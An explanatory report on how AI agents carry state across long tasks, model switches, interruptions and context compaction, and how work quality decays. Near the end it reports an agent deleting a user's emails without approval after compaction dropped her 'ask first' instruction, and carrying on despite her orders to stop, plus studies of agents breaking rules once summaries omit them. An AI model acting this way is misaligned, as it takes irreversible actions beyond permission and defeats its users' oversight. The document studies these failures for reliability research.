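# Long-running AI tasks and changes of model: reliability, interruptions and irreversible steps

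## What does an AI agent carry from one step of a long task to the next?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message; ordinary software carries it out and returns the result; the model then chooses the next action. People use agents for programming, data analysis, customer service and scientific research, and some jobs now run to hundreds of steps. During a job, the company that supplies the model may route the work to a different one, a session (one continuous run of the agent) may break off and resume, or the software may replace a long record of the work with a short summary. A mistake at one of these points does little harm if the agent is drafting a report, but a lot if it is halfway through deleting customer accounts. How much a change can disrupt the work depends on what was passing from step to step,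 and very little of that is stored in the model.

### One small job in three steps

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project to newcomers.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and runs its tools. It starts by sending the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run a command that prints the README, but not yet the diagram. The harness runs the command.

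For the second step, the harness resends the entire prompt unchanged and adds the model's reasoning, the command and the text of the README. The model can now use that text to draft a diagram and request an edit that adds the diagram to the file. The harness makes the edit and adds the outcome to the record.

The third prompt is longer still. The model requests no tool and tells the user that the diagram is in place. A reply without a tool request ends the loop. When the user in Bolin's example complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, the loop restarts with everything so far plus the complaint.

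That growing record of messages, reasoning, actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The model itself did not change between steps, and at step three its only information about step two was what the harness sent. Bolin calls such requests "stateless", meaning that the server can answer each one without having kept anything from the one before. OpenAI also offers an option to store the record on its server, so that the harness sends only a reference to it, but the model still has no memory of its own.

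Resending the earlier text at every step is expensive. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total sent grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the cost with a cache, which stores the computation for the opening part of a prompt and reuses it as long as that opening matches exactly. The cache adds no information to what is already in the prompt, so it isn't a form of memory, though it is easy to mistake for one. When it expires, the only effect is that the next call costs more.

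Every model also has a context window, the largest amount of text it can handle in one call, counted in tokens (pieces of words). An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then uses compaction, which replaces the long trajectory with a shorter version, and continues without whatever that version leaves out.

### Where the continuity sits

A long task carries over from one step to the next through the visible trajectory, the reasoning that the model produced along the way, and the workspace, which consists of the files, databases and other outside state that the agent's actions change.

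The workspace is the most durable of these. If the conversation about the README were lost, the diagram would still be on the disk. But a file shows what somebody did and seldom why. An agent that finds a diagram with one component missing cannot tell from the file whether somebody forgot the component, left it out to simplify the diagram, or stopped work before adding it.

An agent's reasons for its earlier steps, if recorded at all, are in the model's reasoning. Codex receives this reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, which the harness stores and sends back but cannot read. OpenAI's servers decrypt the block when it returns, so the model gets more information than a person checking the trajectory can see. If the harness passes the job to another company's model, that model can receive the summary but cannot use the encrypted block. When Codex shortens the record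 of a conversation, its current compaction method also includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The operator therefore cannot fully inspect even the shortened record.

A bug in Anthropic's programming agent suggests that losing earlier reasoning can harm an agent's work even when its actions and their results are preserved. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the agent normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that on later turns the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to save money by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the software kept clearing reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model still had its commands and their results,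 and the files were as it had left them, but it worked "increasingly without memory of why" it was doing what it did. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tool.

This comes close to an experiment, because the model, the files and the visible record stayed the same and only the reasoning was lost. But it is not a clean one. Anthropic published no measurement of the damage from this bug alone, and for the first twelve days the model was also set to reason less by default. Anthropic had thought a single clearing of the reasoning harmless enough to ship. The trouble came from continual clearing, which at its worst removed reasoning from the turn in progress. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and the engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because it affected only sessions that had sat idle.

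Some state is more fragile because it never enters the record in readable form. Suppose the model, while reading the README, notices that the installation instructions are out of date and plans to correct them after the diagram. If that plan appears only in its reasoning, clearing the reasoning deletes the plan without triggering an error message. Losing track of a commitment to someone outside the task is more serious. If an agent has told a customer to expect a refund by Friday, the only evidence of that promise may be in the customer's inbox rather than in any file the agent will open again. A successor that reads only the accounts database will see that the refund is unpaid, but not that it was promised by Friday. It may miss the deadline, or pay twice if a bank is already processing the payment.

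### A longer context, a new session, a different model

When Claude Code became forgetful that spring, Anthropic had not swapped the model for a weaker one. Users might well have concluded that it had, because several different events look much alike to them.

In the simplest case, the same model keeps working in a longer and longer context. A user might keep asking for changes to a README, for example. By the hundredth step the prompt is enormous, but it still contains every earlier step. Any problems in this case come from the length of the context.

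If the user closes the conversation and starts a new one with the same model the next morning, the model and the files are the same, but the trajectory and the reasoning are gone except for what someone wrote down. Notes can make up for part of this loss, and how much seems to depend on the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported a test on the card game *Slay the Spire* in which the model could keep notes in files. The notes improved Fable 5's play three times as much as they improved that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One game is weak evidence, but the result fits the general point that notes help only to the extent that the model writes useful ones and then uses them.

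In a model change, a different model, or a different version of the same one, produces the next step. This can preserve more of the record than starting a new session does. Because every call sends the record afresh, the harness can send the next call to another model and include the entire visible trajectory. The new model then has to interpret a history of decisions it did not make. In Codex, the instructions also change, because each model comes with its own set, and the cached computation no longer matches.

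Fable 5 made this kind of handoff routine. At launch, when Anthropic's safety filters flagged a request as touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the copying of the model's abilities, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. This automatic switch is called a fallback. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallbacks. The share is probably lower for long tasks, since a task of several hundred requests gives the filters several hundred chances to flag one. The subject matters even more. Most biology requests fell back at launch, so a long genomics project on Fable 5 would have changed models repeatedly.

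These events can also occur together, as when a session ends on one model and resumes on another. If the work then gets worse, either the lost trajectory or the new model could equally be the cause, and often only the operator of the harness can tell which. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot reliably group separate requests to its public API into sessions. When a customer has built the agent, the model's supplier therefore cannot reliably tell which requests belong to one task.

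### How long agents work unattended

The length of unattended work can mean time on the clock or the difficulty of the job, and the two give very different numbers.

Most runs are short. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. In January 2026, the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure from three months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes per task for that model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with a score of 72.6%. The company's previous model took about 75 minutes and scored lower, so a longer run does not indicate a better agent. Anthropic reported at the June launch that Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted, had done more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research,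 though this was a developer's showcase of what is possible rather than a typical run.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete with its "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The agent usually needs far less time than the human. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is the repair of a complex system, where each fix exposes new faults that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Such work suffers when the agent loses track of what it has already tried.

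METR's latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

An agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, reveals little about the lengths at which it almost never fails. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to such results, on a logarithmic scale of task length. A curve of this shape through those two points reaches 99% at about half a minute. That estimate is unreliable because the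 simple curve fits poorly in the region where the extrapolation starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that they hardly get more difficult for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

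The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who has watched an agent do the same job well several times therefore knows more about its reliability on that job than they could learn from the time horizon alone.

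Real assignments are messier than test tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays figures that OpenAI published on 18 November for work its own researchers delegate. In October, agents finished 46% of tasks worth two to four human hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the gain may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the failure rate on complex code for running models at 75%. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

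Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolates from benchmarks to estimate that the best models of 1 September have an 80% horizon (the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time) of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's internal data support, which would put the real figure at about twelve minutes. The ratio rests on Naam's own reconstruction, and an 80% threshold is hard to reach when people assign vague or impossible tasks, because if more than a fifth of the short tasks are like that, no model reaches 80% at any length. But operators give agents vague and impossible tasks too, and an agent left alone with one may keep acting for a long time before anybody checks.

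## How does the quality of the work change as a task grows longer?

An agent's work can get worse over a long task for two reasons. A model may use information less well when the prompt is long, even if everything in the prompt is correct. Mistakes may also accumulate in the files, even if the prompt stays short, so that each step starts from slightly worse material than the last. Starting a new session with a short prompt helps with the first problem but doesn't repair damaged files. It may even make the damage harder to spot, because the new session doesn't include the original versions.

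### Long inputs

The usual evidence that models can handle very long prompts is a test called needle in a haystack. The tester hides one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model about it, and most recent models score almost perfectly. Hong, Troynikov and Huber ran harder versions of this test on 18 models for *Context Rot* (2025). They worked at Chroma, which sells software for selecting the relevant text to put in a prompt, so the company stands to gain if long prompts work badly. But the design is fair, and they published their code. They kept each question the same and added only irrelevant text, so a harder question could not explain a fall in accuracy.

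In one test, the researchers asked models for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. They wrote eight sentences that answered the question, some close to its wording and others vaguer, to hide in the input. When the input was short, the better models could handle all eight. As it grew, accuracy fell, and fell faster for the vaguer sentences. Decoys, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy further. When the models failed, Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. A confident wrong answer is much more dangerous when an agent is about to make a payment.

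In the test closest to an agent's situation, Hong and colleagues asked models 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. When asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Letting models reason before answering improved their scores on both versions, but they still did better with the short one.

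Models became less accurate even at copying as the text grew longer. In one test, they had to reproduce a list of one repeated word with a single different word somewhere in it, and the list ranged from 25 to 10,000 words. This happened in every model family, and some models produced words that were not in the original. The result matters for agents because one that rewrites a whole file to change one line has to copy all the other lines.

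Longer prompts can make a model less accurate even when it can find the relevant passage, so retrieval failures may not fully explain these results. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, put filler text between the facts and the question, and asked the model to solve them. In a separate test, the model had to recite the facts and the question, and a single wrong character counted as a failure. With the prompt stretched to about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 out of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

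Du and colleagues then removed the distraction by replacing the filler with blank space, but the models still got worse. In one example, a model calculated that x2 equals 100, then wrote three steps later that it did not have the value of x2. Finally, the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that the only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%. The researchers connect this to a bias, learned in training, about where in a text the relevant material sits.

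It is less clear how far this applies to bigger models. Du and colleagues measured recitation on only two small open models, partly because the larger ones sometimes refused to recite long passages. With 30,000 tokens of blank filler, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and only 1 on the exam questions, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics. But the Claude model in the same test lost 67.6 points on the exam questions. Even among the strong models of the time, the harm from added length ranged from none to severe, depending on the model and the task.

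To address this, the team had the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. On mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, the other small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the right facts to copy. Compaction uses a similar idea but is harder, because the software must select what to keep before anyone knows which details later steps will need.

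All of these models are now several generations old. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page of benchmark results, covers the models of autumn 2026. In one of its tests, HANDBOOK.md, agents carry out office tasks while following long instructions modelled on corporate policy. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 52.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 36.6%. This kind of work is evidently still hard for current models, but the scores do not isolate the effect of length. To measure that effect, Surge AI would have to set the same tasks with only the relevant rules in the prompt, as Chroma did with its chat histories.

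### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

In a real conversation, the growing prompt also contains the model's own earlier answers, and some of those are wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the same models received everything at once. These conversations were short by the standards of agents, so prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The models tended to guess at missing details, produce a full answer too early, and then stick to it after the user had supplied the real details. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with complete instructions. The larger change was in consistency, as the same model might do well on a task in one conversation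 and badly on it in the next.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a model's past errors cause new ones. In a deliberately tedious task, the model looked up numbers in a table it had been given and added them to a running total at each turn. The researchers then edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models also showed this effect, but it was largely absent in models that reasoned before answering.

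Most agents now run on reasoning models, so they are probably less prone to this than the 2025 averages suggest. Still, if mistakes in the record can make a model more likely to make others, cutting a session short or starting again from a clean statement of the task may sometimes improve the work.

### Damage that builds up in the files

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) removes the conversation and examines only what happens to the documents. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and Python code. In each domain, the model receives real documents of a few thousand tokens, along with related but unnecessary files of 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, and carries out editing jobs that a professional might delegate.

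Grading thousands of such edits would normally require an answer key for each one, so the researchers paired every edit with its inverse. In one example, the first instruction is to split a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the second is to merge the files back into one ledger in chronological order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so any difference is an error. The next pair of edits starts from the model's last output, including any errors. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions.

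After *k* interactions, the score is

$$RS@k = \mathrm{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where *s* is the original document, $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the version that remains after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate measure for each domain. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams costs points, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms does not. A loss of 25% therefore means that the document has lost a quarter of its score, which is not the same as losing a quarter of its words.

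Each edit ran in a separate session, where the model saw only the current files and one instruction. Damage could pass between sessions only through the files, so neither a growing conversation nor a record full of old mistakes can explain the decline.

The table gives the average scores as percentages for six of the 19 models. The last column shows how many runs included at least one "critical failure", which Laban and colleagues define as a loss of 10 points or more in a single round trip.

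| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three leading models lost about 25% on average over the 20 interactions, and all 19 models lost about 50% on average. A short trial would have been a poor predictor of these results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly equal scores after two interactions but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

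Individual runs mostly went wrong in jumps, though the averages make the decline look gradual. A model would reconstruct the document almost perfectly for several rounds, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. These critical failures accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for the three leading models, although most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none. An operator who stops checking after the first few faultless edits will miss much of the damage. The stronger models' errors are also harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept each item in place but got its content wrong. A reader may notice that a recipe is missing an ingredient but has no reason to question a plausible quantity.

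The loss slows over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing the same fraction of its score as in the first round trip, it would have finished at about 56% instead of 71.5%. Part of the reason may be that most documents came with fewer than ten different edits, so the test began to repeat them, and a repeated edit does less further damage to a passage it has already garbled. But when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%, with no sign of levelling off.

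Although each prompt in DELEGATE-52 starts afresh, the length of the input still matters. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the unnecessary files also raised its score, by only 0.4 points after two interactions but by 6.3 points after 20. A longer input makes each edit slightly less reliable, and any errors stay in the file. Somebody who tested only two edits with and without the extra files would probably conclude that the files were harmless.

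Python is the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models completed the 20 interactions with practically no loss, which the researchers define as a score of at least 98%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Laban and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that models do best where a program can check their answers during training, as it can with code. Models also did worse at splitting, merging and classifying, which rearrange an entire document, than at local changes to a piece of text. The number of steps alone is therefore a bad predictor of quality, because 20 steps may leave a document almost intact or ruin it, depending on the kind of work.

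### Do real agents decay like this?

DELEGATE-52 is an artificial test because half of its 20 interactions only undo the other half, for example by merging a ledger that the model has just split. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well content survives editing, not how good each edit is. The score can't show which half of a round trip went wrong, and a model could score well by making a superficial change that is easy to reverse. To check for this, they had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 individual edits. It found that the models had at least partly attempted the instruction in 93.8% of cases. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are easier to undo, so if anything the published scores may be slightly too high.

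*EditPropBench* (2026) tests one-way edits. It changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether a model also corrects the claims that depend on it. For example, if a result becomes weaker, a sentence elsewhere that calls it a large improvement may have to change too. The best system missed roughly 30% of the harder cases, where the dependent claim was implicit or loosely worded. In DELEGATE-52, models make the opposite mistake and change things they should have left alone. EditPropBench does not follow the document through a long series of edits, but a missed correction also stays in the file, and a model that finds the two conflicting passages in a later session may have no way to tell which is right.

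A more serious problem is that DELEGATE-52 has no human comparison. Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, wondered how a person would do on the same test. A human assistant who had to retype a ledger 20 times would also introduce errors. The test can therefore show that models damage documents, but not that a person would be safer.

The best-known objection concerns the tools. In the main experiment, the models had none and returned complete new versions of the files. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. With it, the results got worse by 6 points on average and by about 3 for GPT-5.4. The programmer Simon Willison found this suspicious in a May 2026 Hacker News thread, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a file and then writing out the whole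 of it was "just round-tripping with an extra step". Modern programming agents have commands that replace one passage and leave the rest of the file untouched, and a better harness would have made more use of them.

This objection is good but not conclusive. The models were free to make targeted changes by running code, and GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits. In the same discussion, a developer of programming tools doubted that replacing passages is any more accurate than rewriting the file. Another participant complained that code comments disappear when Claude Code, which has commands for replacing passages, moves part of a program to another file. These are anecdotes, but a simple replacement command does not help with moving text, because the model still has to reproduce the passage in its new place.

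Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test and says its harness should not be taken to represent production systems, which can reduce such errors through specialised tools and repeated checking. That is plausible, but the post does not measure how much a production system would reduce them.

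Other research gives limited, conflicting evidence about how much a harness can help. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model fixed and changed how the harness managed the record. The new version shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With it, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 programming tasks, up from 43, a gain of 17 percentage points. However, the context window was limited to 20,480 tokens, which is very small by current standards and makes managing the record unusually valuable. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared harnesses on two recent models and found that the choice changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points, although it changed the number of tokens used by a factor of up to 40. Both studies concern code, where DELEGATE-52 found little decay, so they don't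 show whether a good harness would prevent the decay in the ledger.

The models in DELEGATE-52 are no longer the best available. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after that version of GPT-4o, scored 71.5%. At that pace, the 25% loss is probably too pessimistic for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, but nobody appears to have published their scores. The pattern of errors may not change, however. In the results so far, better models suffered critical failures later and in fewer rounds, but they were no better at avoiding small errors, and critical failures still made up most of their losses. With a newer model, an operator might see fifty clean edits to a list of suppliers before one puts the wrong account number next to a name. If the next job is to pay everybody on the list, an agent starting a fresh session will treat that number as correct.

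## What is lost when a session is interrupted, summarised or restarted?

An agent that opens a damaged supplier list in a new session has the list but not the history of how it was damaged. How much of that history it can recover depends on how the old session ended and what the harness had saved by then.

### What the agent gets back

A well-built harness can restore nearly everything after a crash. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, describes a hosted service in which the harness writes each event to a log stored outside itself. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and continues from the last event. An earlier design kept the log, the harness and the agent's working files in one container (an isolated software environment), so when the container failed, the session was lost. Even a log stored elsewhere can be missing the latest result. If the harness sends a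 payment and crashes before recording the result, the resumed agent needs to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

An idle period is similar, except that the world may have changed in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, Claude Code saves each session's trajectory to disk as it runs. A user who resumes the next morning gets the conversation back if the file is still on the same machine and no bug strips out the reasoning, as one did in spring 2026. But Anthropic says the harness rereads its settings files at launch, so the agent may resume under settings that somebody edited overnight. The record also shows any document the agent read yesterday as it was then, so the agent has to check whether the document has changed.

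Compaction removes more, although the agent keeps working. After the model writes the summary, Claude Code rereads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, but it restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. It also reloads the project's main instruction file, but not the rules that apply only to particular folders. Those rules had been loaded into the conversation, and Anthropic warns that compaction summarises them away with the rest. If the session is resumed later, it starts from the last summary, the messages that compaction left alone and whatever followed, so the summarised messages are still missing.

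After a deliberate fresh start, the agent has only the task, the files and any notes. It must work out what the previous session changed and why, which approaches failed, which checks passed and what is left to do.

### The price of half-finished work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much effort this takes. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects in which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model started each task. The researchers interrupted it at three points: after its first change to the source code, after its first test result following a change, and after its first change in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the 75 runs reached the third point, so the researchers ended up with 181 half-finished projects.

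A successor model then took over each project in four separate runs, always with the original task and the same files. In one run it received nothing else. In each of the other three it also received one of the following: the full record of the earlier work, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. The three successor models (the same Qwen, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Devstral) gave a total of 2,172 runs. In the table, an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

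| Successor | Handover | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| | Full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| | Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Files only | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| | Full record | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
| | Structured note | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
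| Devstral | Files only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
| | Full record | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| | Structured note | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Even when the same model continues the work, as in the Qwen rows, a successor with only the files needs more than twice as many events as one with the full record. The full record makes the opening prompt about twelve times longer, but it halves the total number of tokens because the successor reads fewer files and repeats fewer tests.

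The effect on success is much smaller. For Qwen, the gain of 4.4 percentage points from structured notes could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The gain from the full record just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.035), with no correction for the number of comparisons. Only Devstral clearly solved more tasks with every kind of handover.

The solved rate also combines two different jobs, preserving a finished fix and completing unfinished work. In 61 of the 181 cases, the interrupted agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave the fix alone. With just the files, Qwen spoiled 11.5% of these fixes and Devstral 23%. With structured notes, Qwen spoiled 4.9% and Devstral 6.6%. Spoiling fewer finished fixes accounted for four of the eight cases in Qwen's net gain from structured notes. On the 110 unfinished projects, the notes raised Qwen's success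 rate only from 23.6% to 26.4%, and Gemma did slightly worse with them.

KC and Budathoki did not include uninterrupted runs, so their results measure the effect of a missing record, not the effect of the pause itself. They also used models that are small by current standards. A frontier model might reconstruct the earlier work faster, though it would probably have a longer history to reconstruct. Finally, they generated the notes afterwards from a complete log and did not count the work of writing them. This is impossible if a crash destroys the log, so an agent that may lose its session has to write notes as it works.

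### What to put in a handover note

The structured note has 14 fields. Software fills the first seven from the logs, so a failed test is recorded even if the model would have left it out. The model fills the other seven. In this invented example, an agent has to stop halfway through changing how a shop's invoicing program rounds sales tax.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State of the project | Edits not yet saved to the version history |
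| Changed source files | `tax.py` |
| Other files left behind | `compare.csv` |
| Test outcome since the last change | 11 passes, 1 failure |
| Last test command | `pytest tests/test_tax.py` |
| Last test evidence | Partial refund gives 4.16, should be 4.17 |
| Status | Unfinished |
| Understanding of the problem | Rounding every line makes totals differ from the accounts by a cent or two |
| Work completed | Tax now rounds once, on the invoice total |
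| Evidence observed | Totals match the accounts on 40 sample invoices |
| Failures observed | Refund code still rounds every line |
| Remaining uncertainty | Should refunds on old invoices keep the old rounding? |
| How to roll back | Restore `tax.py` from the version history; customer data is unchanged |
| Next action | Change `refunds.py`, then rerun the tests |

Without the note, a successor would find a tidy edit to `tax.py` that works on ordinary invoices, and might well conclude the job was finished.

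A structured note can also omit important details. On one task, the note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The successor failed with it but succeeded with either the summary or the full record. On another, only the structured note led to a solution, because it identified the bug, the relevant test and the doubts about the partial fix. Some successors kept working from a wrong diagnosis in the notes, despite an instruction in the prompt to treat the notes as evidence to check.

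None of the 14 fields is for the user's standing instructions. The experiment didn't need such a field because every successor received the original task word for word. After a compaction, though, a session may keep only the parts of the original request that its summary repeats.

### How a summary loses "ask before deleting"

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, posted about connecting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction". Her screenshots show it running commands to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except for a list of emails to keep.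 She wrote "Do not do that", and two minutes later "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The claim that compaction was the cause comes from Yue herself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on her account. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another post, in which she says she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and may have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after new orders to stop. Perhaps the harness did not pass them on in time.

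Her explanation is plausible, however, because a summary is meant to let the work continue. To continue a half-finished inbox review, a model needs the list of emails it has picked out and the next step, but not the instruction to wait for permission. If the summary omits that instruction, the next call to the model contains a list of emails to delete but no requirement to ask first.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) staged a similar case 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a scripted message to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Restating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened partly because some summaries described the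 task as deleting spam when the request was for suggestions, and one restated sentence did not always outweigh that. The agent may also have taken "continue" as permission.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models follow rules a company might set, such as never sending email outside its own domain, when the user later asks for exactly what the rule forbids. Seven models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After the context was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30% of runs on average, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model. To confirm the cause, Chen edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when Chen put it back.

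Summarising mainly increased violations of rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless somebody stated them. Violations of arbitrary company rules rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. "Ask before deleting" belongs with the company rules, because there is nothing wrong with deleting spam. Rules in the system message, which the harness leaves intact, lost none of their effect, while the same rules given as a user's standing instruction lost the most. Chen's summaries were very short, which probably exaggerates the problem. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

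In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used stronger models and tasks that run for hours. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from a working copy whose code it can't read. It must not copy the original, use the internet, or build its version out of the original. The summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Each summary draws on the one before, so an omitted rule can rarely be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

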